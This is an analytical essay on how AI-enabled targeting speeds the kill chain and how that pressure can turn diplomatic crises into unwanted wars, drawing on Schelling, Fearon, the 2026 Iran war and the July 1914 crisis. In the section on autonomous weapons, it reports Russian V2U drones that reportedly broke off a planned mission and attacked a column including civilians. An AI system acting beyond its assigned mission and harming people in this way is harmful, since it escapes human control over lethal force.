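# How speed pressure in AI-enabled targeting and firing can turn a diplomatic crisis into an unwanted war

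## What is speed pressure, and how has AI shortened the path from finding a target to firing?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the time between finding a target and firing on it. When war is certain, that speed can save a state's forces, because the side that fires first destroys weapons that would otherwise have hit it. But the same advantage can turn a crisis that talks could still settle into a war that neither side wanted, because each government has a reason to fire before its rival does and before the negotiators have finished. Waiting is militarily risky in both situations, but it preserves a chance of peace only if talks can still succeed.

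Diplomacy is slow partly because governments have to verify information, work out what an adversary intends and open channels of communication, according to Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace*. Engineers, meanwhile, generally design military algorithms to speed up the response.

### The basic terms

A *diplomatic crisis* is a dispute in which states see a real chance of war and little time to act, but have not begun to fight. *Escalation* is a step up in the scale or kind of force used, or the move from a dispute to fighting. An *unwanted war* is one that both sides would have given up something to avoid when the crisis began. This definition excludes any war that one government wanted all along, since haste did not cause that war, though it may have changed when it started.

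A *preemptive strike* is an attack that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. A *preventive war* is one that a state begins because it expects the other side to grow stronger later. A convincing phone call can remove the reason for a preemptive strike, since the belief behind it may be false, but it can't stop a rival's economy from growing. Faster targeting mostly affects preemption, because a government worried about the balance of power in ten years gains little from saving six hours in its targeting.

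*First-strike advantage* is how much better a state fares in war if it strikes first than if its enemy does. *Speed pressure* is the push to decide or fire sooner than one otherwise would, for fear of losing by waiting. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when tension is high. Two bitter enemies with well-protected forces may be more stable than two states with a modest quarrel and exposed forces.

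Speed pressure can build even when neither side set out to attack. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that when each side fears that waiting makes it more vulnerable, both can acquire reasons to strike first. She imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific. A surveillance system detects odd fleet movements near a contested strait, software combines satellite images, radar and radio emissions, and an automated alert suggests that the other side is preparing to deploy missiles. Within minutes, political leaders have a brief with confidence scores and options for a preemptive attack, while the reason for the movements is still uncertain. The scenario is an illustration, not proof, but it shows how software can speed up every step before the leaders' decision without making it any easier for them to judge whether an attack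 is really coming.

### The targeting cycle, step by step

The *targeting cycle*, which soldiers also call the kill chain, runs from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Militaries were trying to shorten it long before they had AI. In CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella write that the cycle for air strikes could take weeks or months in the Second World War. By 2000 the head of US Air Combat Command, John Jumper, wanted to destroy newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Australian think tank Institute for Economics & Peace.

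The cycle begins with finding, which means noticing that something in the sensor data may be a target. The obstacle is the volume of data. Jones and Kinsella note that the US Air Force already worried in 2010 about having more drone footage than its analysts could watch. Image-recognition software watches such footage for them. Ukraine's former deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told the BBC, as Arab News reported in September 2026, that AI went through more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month and placed the targets it identified on a map. This saves analysts hours, but it does not bring a satellite overhead any sooner or reveal a launcher kept under a roof.

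The next step is fixing, which means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. Software can merge images, radar and intercepted communications and attach a confidence score to the result. That score is an estimate based on the data the system has, so old data can quickly produce a wrong answer. In the 2026 Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab that had shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base until 2016. Vision of Humanity cites a preliminary investigation that attributed the strike, most likely an American one, to outdated intelligence. Nobody has confirmed whether AI played any part in it.

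Tracking follows a target as it moves. It matters most for a *fleeting target*, one that forces can strike only for a short time because it moves or hides. The standard example is Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991. CNA's commentators write that a launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it. A decade later, the armed Predator drone removed much of that delay because it could both watch a target and fire on it. AI can also follow many objects at once and find one again after it has passed out of view, provided that some sensor still covers the area.

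To choose a weapon, staff must work out which aircraft or missiles are in range, what they carry, and whether they are needed elsewhere. Software can rank the options almost at once, but it cannot move a weapon into range. Some American bombers flew more than 30 hours round trip from the United States to strike Iran, LatestLY reported from a Pentagon briefing, so roughly half of that time passed before the bombs fell.

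At the approval stage, a human decides whether to strike. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes how British doctrine divides the advice for this decision. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should, given how the strike might affect a coalition or a later settlement. AI can assemble the file these people read, but the judgement itself gets faster only if they deliberate less. Watson counts review and political oversight among the frictions that have kept military capability from automatically becoming military action. In a diplomatic crisis, whether the force should strike matters most, because the first approved strike would start the war.

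Then the weapon has to get there. A subsonic cruise missile covers about 15 kilometres a minute, so it needs an hour to reach a target 900 kilometres away, however quickly a computer picked the target. AI can steer a weapon through jamming at the end of its flight but does not make it fly faster. (The defender's warning time comes out of that same hour.)

The last step is assessment, or checking what the strike did. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike in seconds, but only once the smoke has cleared and a drone or satellite has passed over to take the second picture. Some damage is not visible from above.

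AI can greatly shorten analysis and planning, but it doesn't make the missile fly faster. As analysis and planning shrink, the commander's approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysis and planning take six hours, approval takes 20 minutes and the missile flies for 40. The cycle lasts seven hours, and approval accounts for about 5 per cent of it. If software cuts analysis and planning to five minutes, the cycle falls to 65 minutes, and the same 20 minutes of approval make up almost a third. Nobody has hurried the commander yet, but approval is now the largest delay that the staff can still reduce, and a staff that measures itself by cycle time will look to shorten it next.

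### The Maven Smart System and the Iran war

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to have computers examine surveillance imagery. According to Vision of Humanity, its machine-learning models classify objects in the incoming data and score each detection. Once someone has formally identified a target, the system recommends weapons and ranked courses of action. A human officer then either authorises the strike or passes the file up for further approval. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers with Maven handled a targeting workload that had occupied about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If the same 20 soldiers shared that load, each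 would have 72 seconds per decision.

The war that the United States and Israel opened against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the cumulative total at about 6,000 after 13 days. Later editions raised it to more than 11,000 by 28 March, and CENTCOM had passed 13,000 by 6 April, though press accounts often date that figure to 9 April. The pace fell from about 420 targets a day in the twelve days after the opening to about 310 a day from then until 28 March, and about 220 a day from then until 6 April.

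These totals measure how much the force struck, which depends on aircraft and munitions as well as software, and don't show how long any one target took. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a more useful figure on 8 April, when he said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. The quick cycle was valuable for these targets. The other two-thirds or so presumably came from lists that planners had prepared, and for a building on such a list it hardly matters whether the computer needs a second or an afternoon.

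Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, made the broadest claim about speed in a video of 11 March, saying that AI tools can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into ...". The fuller quotation in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) shows that he was talking about sifting data so that leaders could decide faster. He did not name the systems or specify the processes. Vision of Humanity treats his remark as apparent confirmation that the military had reached its goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, but what he said does not establish that.

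Cooper also said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". On 16 April he told reporters at the Pentagon that humans are "always in the loop", as quoted in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. No public evidence contradicts him. But the assurance is narrow, because it would hold whether an officer studied a file for two hours or glanced at it for ten seconds before making the final decision.

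### When the machine fires

Maven is a *decision-support system*, software that sorts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference is whether a person chooses the particular target. Summers points out that a missile that steers itself after launch is not an autonomous weapon, because a human has already decided what it should hit. Automated air defences are autonomous weapons by this definition, and militaries accepted them long before the present AI boom. They shoot down incoming objects without human approval for each one, but only within narrow limits that humans set beforehand.

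American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but, as Arab News notes, it does not require human control in real time. Anthropic's language model Claude is reportedly used in Maven to turn intelligence reports into plain language, but the company refused to let the Pentagon use it in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such models are not reliable enough. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating the company a supply-chain risk.

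In practice, a decision-support system can come very close to making the decision itself. Israeli officers told the magazines +972 and Local Call that they spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. One described himself as a stamp of approval. This is an extreme case of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

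Firing without a human has gone furthest in Ukraine. In the more limited, well-established form, Ukrainian crews use drones that lock on to a target, usually one a person has picked, and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves so that Russian jamming cannot cut them off. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that the armed forces approved in September 2023, goes further because it recognises 64 categories of Russian equipment and can carry out a strike after losing its radio link, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026).

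The clearest case of a drone that selects its own targets is Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence identified in June 2025. Captured V2Us contained a commercial Nvidia computer that finds and selects targets with no link to an operator once the drone is airborne. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly broke off a planned mission, circled together and attacked a column of vehicles and civilians. The Institute for Economics & Peace concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous combat drone, and cites a Ukrainian estimate of 30 to 50 V2U flights a day by mid-2025. That rate would come to between 11,000 and 18,000 flights a year, whereas Ukraine's procurement agency alone supplied 2.4 million small piloted drones in a year.

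Myronenko disagreed, saying that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that Ukraine had "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices, Vision of Humanity reported in spring 2026. Much of this disagreement is about the word "fully". By the definition above, the V2U is an autonomous weapon if the Ukrainian analysis of it is right, even though a human still chooses when and roughly where to send it. The evidence up to spring 2026 suggests that autonomous guidance in the last stretch was in regular use, while autonomous choice of targets was real but much less common. All of this happened in a war already under way, so there were no pre-war negotiations for a machine's first shot to cut short.

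### The claim of "one day to five seconds"

Many articles now repeat that the time from detection to attack has fallen from nearly a day to five seconds. Al Majalla attributes the figure to "some systems". It comes from the Institute for Economics & Peace, whose chart of target-to-fire times looks like this, with a note added on what each clock seems to measure:

| System | Period | Time | What the clock covers |
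|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 1980s | 1 day | Planning a mission |
| Satellite-guided bomb (JDAM) | Early 2000s | 1 hour | Cue to strike |
| GIS Arta, Ukrainian artillery network | 2017 | 20 minutes | Target report to firing |
| GIS Arta with AI-cued sensors | 2023–2024 | 1 minute | Target report to firing |
| Lavender | 2024 | 20 seconds | A human's review of one target |
| V2U | 2025 | 5 seconds | The drone's own choice of target at the end of its flight |

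The five-second time on the list applies only to the V2U, a Russian drone. The report's executive summary attributes it to autonomous systems in "Ukraine and Iran", but the chapter on AI names only the V2U and gives no comparable time for Iran. The summary also gives a different date for the cruise missile, placing it in the 1990s.

The bigger problem is that the comparison is between different activities. Planning a cruise-missile mission includes finding the target, choosing the route and getting approval. The V2U's five seconds leave out the decision to launch it, the choice of area and the whole flight there. Dividing one time by the other gives a speed-up of about 17,000 times, which doesn't describe any real process. GIS Arta offers the only like-for-like comparison on the chart, because the same artillery does the same job before and after the improvement. Its time fell from 20 minutes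 to one, a twentyfold speed-up, so a mobile gun crew that needs five minutes to pack up and drive off would no longer have time to escape.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

In a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and tells them that "speed wins". The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Critics most often quote his statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

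In context, most of the memorandum's language about speed concerns how quickly the military adopts AI, so it would be wrong to cite it as an order to fire sooner. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also lists testing and certification among the areas to clear of "blockers".

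The two kinds of speed do overlap, however. One of the seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with AI. Every flagship project must report its operational cycle time to the deputy secretary each month. An office that has to show a falling cycle time every month and has already automated the analysis is in the same position as the invented staff above, with its 20 minutes of approval.

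There is a reasonable case for this emphasis on speed. If a rival fields fast targeting and the United States does not, American forces could lose a war before their commanders understand it, and a visibly slow force may even invite attack. This argument is based on wartime conditions, and so is the memorandum, in which Hegseth instructs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The rule makes sense in wartime, when delay can lead to lost ships and dead soldiers. But the department is to apply it in peacetime as well, to systems that would also be running during a diplomatic crisis. The memorandum requires measures of how fast those systems work, but its unclassified text contains no instruction on when a commander should slow them down.

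## When does the advantage of striking first cause a war that talks could have prevented?

Two governments can both know that the side that fires first would do better in a war and still both prefer peace, so a first-strike advantage does not start a war by itself. To explain why one of them might fire anyway, Schelling looked at how armed opponents can make each other more afraid, and the political scientist James Fearon looked at why a peace deal that suits both sides may not hold.

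### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small fear of attack can feed on itself until it produces one. In the version published as a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, and that the other thinks the same of him. Either could then fire in self-defence, even though the other would only have fired for the same reason.

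It seems natural that fears of a surprise attack would build, with each round of "he thinks I think" adding a little to the danger. Schelling tested this with a simple game between two states. Each state gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has some chance, known to both, of attacking even when it shouldn't, for example because of a mistake or an irrational leader.

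If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, a state that plans to hold back can expect 0.64 on average, and one that plans to attack can expect 0.4. Both hold back, and their fear of each other adds nothing to the original 20 per cent. If the chance is 80 per cent on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the danger stays at its original level until the chance reaches 50 per cent, beyond which war is certain. Schelling looked for a gradual build-up of fear but did not find one between players who calculate correctly and know the odds.

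But war can break out even if only one state is dangerous. If one side has an 80 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and the other only 20 per cent, the steadier side has to attack in self-defence, and the erratic side, foreseeing this, attacks too. So a government with calm officers and reliable equipment can still start the war.

Schelling did find ways for fear to build up gradually. One is ordinary nervousness. When a householder confronts a burglar, the householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and gets more frightened, and the householder sees that. Fear can also build up without nervousness if a warning system is imperfect and can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given amount of money, staff can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will tell its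 staff to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the danger may settle at a higher level or keep rising.

Both states would be safer if both demanded better evidence. An agreement to do so is hard to enforce, because the standard depends partly on how officers will judge the next alarm, which no inspector can see. In a decision-support system, the equivalent might be the confidence score at which an alert goes to a minister. A programmer could change that score in a minute without moving any missiles.

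The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that rational adversaries do not fall into this kind of spiral, as Fearon notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Schelling's first result was similar. Their disagreement matters less in a real crisis than it may seem, because officers get nervous and warning systems make mistakes.

### Why haste makes false alarms dangerous

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that decisions cause even the wars people call accidental. A false alarm from a faulty radar, for example, is dangerous only if a leader feels compelled to act before anyone can check it. A leader who would gain nothing by striking an hour before the enemy, and lose nothing by striking an hour after, can wait for better evidence. If that hour would decide the war, the leader is under great pressure to treat the alarm as real, and knows that the rival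 is under the same pressure.

The number of accidents is therefore a poor measure of the danger of war. Schelling's example was the American practice of keeping some bombers in the air at all times. He was willing to suppose that critics were right that this would cause more accidents. But a country with bombers safely airborne has less reason to react to an ambiguous warning, so the risk of war could fall even as accidents increased. Counting the errors of AI systems calls for the same caution, because an error is much less dangerous when staff have a day to discover it than when they have four minutes.

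Schelling took the argument further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes at length. The worst confrontation, he wrote, is one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and to lose if it is slow. In a sentence that another blog, Athenarium, also quotes, he argued that technology that puts "a premium on haste in a crisis" puts a premium on war itself. The advantage of speed gives leaders a reason to fight that has nothing to do with the original dispute.

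Most of his examples involve nuclear forces, but the argument also applies to conventional ones. He asked readers to imagine Europe in 1914 with a hundred miles of rough water between each country and the enemy that worried it most. The defender could then have sunk the invader's troopships on the way, so even an aggressor would have wanted the other side to start the war. Another of his examples was the Israeli army of the 1960s, which consisted largely of reservists. Israel could not keep so much of its workforce mobilised for long. Once it had called up the reservists, it would have to choose between striking before its enemies had assembled and negotiating to see whether both sides could send their soldiers home.

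Some preparations for war also wear forces down over time. A bomber that takes off on a warning and returns has used fuel and tired its crew, so for a while it is less ready than if it had stayed on the ground. Schelling argues in the Isegoria excerpts that such procedures can force a decision on leaders. A government that has prepared for war must soon either use its forces or accept that they will be weaker than before, while talks may need another week.

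Haste also complicates deterrence. A government can discourage a planned attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer badly in return. But a rival's fear of being struck first does not discourage it from attacking in a crisis. Schelling warned that this fear can make attack look like the conservative choice, a kind of insurance against something worse. Weapons that would work well in a surprise attack but poorly after one add to this fear and do little for deterrence. Forces that can survive an attack allow both sides to follow the rule he recommended, "When in doubt, wait."

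Leaving some of the danger in place may help prevent crises, because states that know how fast one could get out of hand may avoid them. Schelling compared this to a canoe, which may be safer than a rowboat if the passengers are so afraid of tipping it that they stop fighting. The argument is plausible for a government deciding whether to provoke a rival next year, but it is little help to two governments already in a crisis, because the danger makes their situation less stable.

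### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon asked why two sides go to war instead of agreeing on a settlement. Fighting destroys things that both value, so there should be some peaceful division of what they are disputing that leaves both better off.

One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. He pictures two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. The threat of later punishment doesn't solve this, because a man who has been killed can't retaliate.

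The argument can be put into numbers. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p + f when it strikes first and p − f when B does, so f measures the first-strike advantage. War costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB. (Fearon allows the advantage to be uneven, but a symmetrical version is easier to follow.)

By striking first, A can expect p + f − cA. It will keep the peace only if its share of the prize, x, is at least that large. By striking first, B can expect 1 − (p − f) − cB, so it will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than p − f + cB. A deal that neither side wants to break must therefore satisfy both conditions:

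p + f − cA ≤ x ≤ p − f + cB

The gap between the two ends is cA + cB − 2f, so a peaceful division exists only if 2f is no larger than the combined costs of war.

If two states are evenly matched (p = 0.5), each faces war costs of 0.15, and striking first brings no advantage, both will accept any share for A from 0.35 to 0.65. With a first-strike advantage of f = 0.10, A wins 60 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 40 per cent if it strikes second, so the acceptable shares run only from 0.45 to 0.55. The range shrinks by two-thirds, although neither state values the prize differently. With f = 0.16, A insists on at least 0.51 and B will concede no more than 0.49, so no share is acceptable to both.

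The two demands then add up to 0.02 more than the whole prize, while war would cost the two states 0.30 together. If both rushed to attack and cancelled out each other's advantage, each could expect an even chance of the prize less the cost of war, or 0.35. An even split would give each of them 0.5, so both would prefer it to the war they would actually get. The split fails because each state could do better still by accepting it and then attacking.

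Not every technology that favours attackers has this effect. Fearon shows that if a technology reduces an attacker's losses but doesn't change the odds of winning, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows but does not disappear. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely, the range may widen, because leaders who care mostly about survival will give up more to avoid the gamble. The incentive to preempt depends mostly on how much firing first changes the odds of winning, so a weapon that helps the offence does not necessarily increase it.

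Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range of deals both sides would prefer to war. He wrote that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what deal they reached, and that they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, likewise concludes that first-strike advantages rarely outweigh the costs of war. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantages as one of several problems in which large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

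A narrow range of acceptable settlements can still do a lot of harm, because each side hides what it would accept. Negotiators can be clumsy and still find an agreement when both sides would accept any share between 0.35 and 0.65. If the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, an offer that is slightly too greedy falls outside it, and they probably need more rounds of talks to find one that both sides would accept.

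A state also cannot always prove its strength by explaining its plans. Fearon notes that before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its military strength just by announcing it, and revealing how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A state whose advantage depends on speed and surprise has the same problem, because the facts that might persuade its rival to compromise are the ones it most needs to keep secret.

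### One leader's choice

Fearon's calculation is about whether a lasting deal exists. A leader in a crisis faces a more immediate choice between striking now and waiting. The following model illustrates this choice with invented numbers, which are not estimates for any real conflict.

Suppose a leader values peace at 0, a war in which their own state strikes first at −60, and a war in which the rival strikes first at −100. Let q be the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits. Striking first always yields −60, because it starts a war even if the rival would not have attacked. Waiting yields −100 if the rival attacks and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to −100 × q.

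If war is certain, q is 1 and striking first reduces losses by 40. In that case, a general who says that delay will cause more deaths is right. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 60 from striking. Striking first reduces expected losses only when q is above 60/100, or 0.6.

The threshold depends on two possible mistakes. A leader who attacks a rival that would have stayed at peace loses 60 unnecessarily. A leader who waits and is then attacked loses 100, which is 40 more than if he had struck first. Attacking therefore makes sense only when the probability of being attacked is above 60 percent. Schelling compared the same two mistakes in a footnote to his game.

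Now suppose that faster targeting makes a first strike more effective. The attacker destroys more weapons before they can move or fire, so a side loses only 40 if it strikes first and 120 if it is struck first. The threshold falls to 40/120, or 0.33. If q is 0.5, a leader who previously had reason to wait now has reason to strike, even though the rival is no more likely to attack.

| Situation | Chance of attack (q) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of striking first | Cheaper choice |
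|---|---|---|---|---|
| War certain, slower targeting | 1.0 | 100 | 60 | Strike |
| Mild crisis, slower targeting | 0.2 | 20 | 60 | Wait |
| Severe crisis, slower targeting | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| Severe crisis, faster targeting | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | Strike |
| The same, with time for a day of talks | 0.3 | 36 | 40 | Wait |

In half of the severe crises with faster targeting, the rival would never have attacked. A leader who strikes first in every severe crisis loses less on average than one who waits, but starts a war each time, and nobody can tell afterwards which of those wars were unnecessary.

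Both changes in the payoffs lower the threshold. If faster targeting only reduced the attacker's loss, from 60 to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.40. If it only increased the victim's loss, from 100 to 120, the threshold would be 0.50, and striking and waiting would have equal expected losses in the severe crisis. Faster targeting could also help a defender. If better tracking and interception cut the loss from being struck first to 80 and left the attacker's loss at 60, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and waiting would be safer than before. Whether AI raises or lowers the threshold depends on whose weapons it helps most and how well the other side can hide.

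### The value of a day

The model so far allows no time for talks. Suppose that a day of talks has a 40 per cent chance of settling the dispute before any attack. The rival then attacks only if the talks fail, so q falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. With the faster weapons, the average loss is 36 from waiting and 40 from striking, so waiting is again the better choice. Waiting is justified only if the talks have at least a one-in-three chance of success.

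The case for waiting is stronger if the leader can still strike first after talks fail. The leader then loses nothing in the 40 per cent of cases where talks succeed and 40 in the other 60 per cent, an average loss of 24. A government that can wait a day without losing its ability to respond therefore gives up little for a chance of peace. If the decision window closes in an hour, the government has to choose before the negotiators have met, and the average loss is again 60 for waiting and 40 for striking.

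If war is inevitable, talks cannot succeed, and a day's delay only exposes the state to the first blow. With the faster weapons, the loss from that blow is 120 instead of 40. A leader therefore has to judge whether the war can still be avoided, and a faster targeting cycle provides no evidence about that.

Waiting also adds risk in an avoidable crisis. If there is a 5 per cent chance each day that somebody attacks through error or panic, the chance over ten days is about 40 per cent, which is above the lower threshold. Schelling found something similar when his players moved in turn. If every turn brought a new risk and the game was long enough, the player with the first move would attack at once. A long standoff helps only if the governments use it to talk or to reduce the daily danger.

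### How a belief in inevitable war can make itself true

The value of q depends partly on what the leader does, though so far we have treated it as a fixed number that the leader learns from intelligence.

Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent, then learns that its rival has moved missile launchers out of their garrisons. A state that was about to attack would certainly do this, and a state that was merely frightened might do it half the time. By Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, the estimate should rise to 40 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 57 per cent, and a third to 73 per cent. The government therefore needs three such signs before it has a reason to strike with the slower weapons, where the threshold is 60 per cent, but only one with the faster weapons, where the threshold is 33 per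 cent.

(The signs have to be separate. If software fuses a satellite image, a radar track and an intercepted message that all come from the same movement of launchers, counting them as three warnings would be a mistake.)

As the government's estimate of the risk of attack rises, it will probably take sensible precautions, which may include dispersing its launchers, calling up reserves and putting its air defences on alert. The rival sees these steps and makes the same calculation. As Schelling wrote of 1914, the steps a country took to prepare for war were also the steps it would take to launch one. Even a rival that correctly recognises the government is acting out of fear is not reassured, because a frightened government may strike first.

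In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that a policy that would benefit everyone if all states cooperated may bring disaster to a state whose rivals do not. Holding back from a first strike is such a policy. If each government expects the other to hold back, both can safely wait, but if each expects an attack, both will strike first to limit the damage. Either expectation comes true if both governments hold it. A leader who says that war is inevitable may therefore help cause it, and can later cite the enemy's mobilisation as proof of the claim.

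Fearon was sceptical of this explanation. He argued that if neither state wants to attack unless the other does, they have only a coordination problem, and it seems farfetched that they could not solve it by communicating. His objection is a good one when leaders have time. In a week they can exchange messages, correct a misunderstanding and check whether the other side's forces do what was promised, but twenty minutes may be too short for any of this.

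Even when there is time to talk, leaders may not believe a message alone, because someone planning a surprise attack would also promise peace. Actions that an attacker would avoid, such as pulling launchers back or letting foreign observers watch them, are more convincing. But these steps take hours or days, and whichever side takes them first is more exposed in the meantime. Schelling thought that standing down could also be a problem, because each side on high alert would be well placed to attack if the other relaxed too early. He suggested working out a joint timetable for standing down before any emergency.

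### Limits of the model

The most serious weakness is that leaders do not know q. An intelligence service might be able to say only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the threshold is 0.60, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because waiting is the better choice across the whole range. If the threshold is 0.33, the decision depends on which side of it q falls, and the evidence needed to judge that may take days to collect. Faster weapons can thus make good intelligence more valuable while leaving less time to get it.

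A government that fires first may lose allies, break the law and unite its opponents. These harms can be large, and they can't be measured on the same scale as destroyed aircraft. Fearon points out that the political disadvantages of striking first competed with the military advantages until the end of the 1914 crisis. A model that counted only military losses would make preemption look more attractive than it did to the people involved. Leaders can also do things other than attack or wait, such as hiding or dispersing their forces or asking a third country to mediate, though some of these steps will alarm the rival.

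A government is also made up of people with different values. Schelling observed that a hurried decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, whether a particular study is finished, and how forcefully someone argues. A commander with delegated authority to fire may choose differently than the president would have. Having less time to decide probably makes these chance factors matter more, because fewer people can take part and nobody has time to appeal.

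Some leaders want war. If a leader values the likely result of a first strike at +20 and peace at 0, attacking is the better choice at every value of q, and there is no threshold to lower. Waiting can then be a serious mistake for the other side, because a day of talks gives the attacker another day to prepare. Fearon reports that most scholars of war think many or most wars happened because leaders wanted them, and he thought that preventive motives had mattered more in history than preemptive ones. If so, speed pressure is rarely the main cause of war. It matters most in crises where both governments would still accept a deal but each fears that the other will strike while it waits.

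## What do the crises of 1914, 1962, 1967 and 1973 show about haste?

Leaders in a crisis don't have a table of payoffs, but historians can ask how likely those leaders thought war was, how much waiting would have hurt them militarily, and what diplomacy could still have achieved. The answers differ a good deal across the four crises. Diplomacy came too late in July 1914, and Israel attacked in June 1967 while talks were still scheduled. In October 1962 neither superpower attacked the other, and in October 1973 Israel expected an attack within hours but let its enemies fire first.

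These four famous crises are not a random sample. Much of the theory of preemption comes from 1914, and Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, point out the problem with testing a theory on the case that helped inspire it.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and, with German backing, decided to crush it. Russia supported Serbia, and France was Russia's ally, so a war in the Balkans was likely to spread.

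Russia took longer than Germany to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. Germany built its war plan on this difference. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. As the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with Jervis and colleagues, this could work only if Germany moved before Russia's preparations had gone far. Otherwise Germany would have to divide its army and give up the quick victory in the west. Russia could mobilise and then wait behind its own border, but the German plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilising.

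| Date | What the governments did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russian ministers agree on secret preparations short of mobilisation |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | The Tsar signs two orders, for partial and for general mobilisation, and at first uses only the partial one |
| 30 July | Germany presses Austria-Hungary to accept mediation; Russia orders general mobilisation |
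| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation; Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stand down |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium; Britain enters the war |

Every great-power government already feared that a great war was inevitable in the near future, according to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*. But their view of this crisis changed within days. As late as 28 July the Kaiser wrote that, after Serbia's reply to the Austrian demands, "every reason for war drops away". By the end of that week he was telling the Tsar that only Russia could still avert a disaster.

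The German generals believed that waiting would weaken their position. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wrote on 28 July that the military situation was getting worse "from day to day". Trachtenberg argues that he was reacting to Russian preparations that German intelligence had detected. Leaders in a crisis act on the advantage they believe an attack will bring, and Moltke and his counterparts in other countries probably overestimated it. Van Evera (1984) notes that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, while Europeans increasingly believed that the attacker would win quickly.

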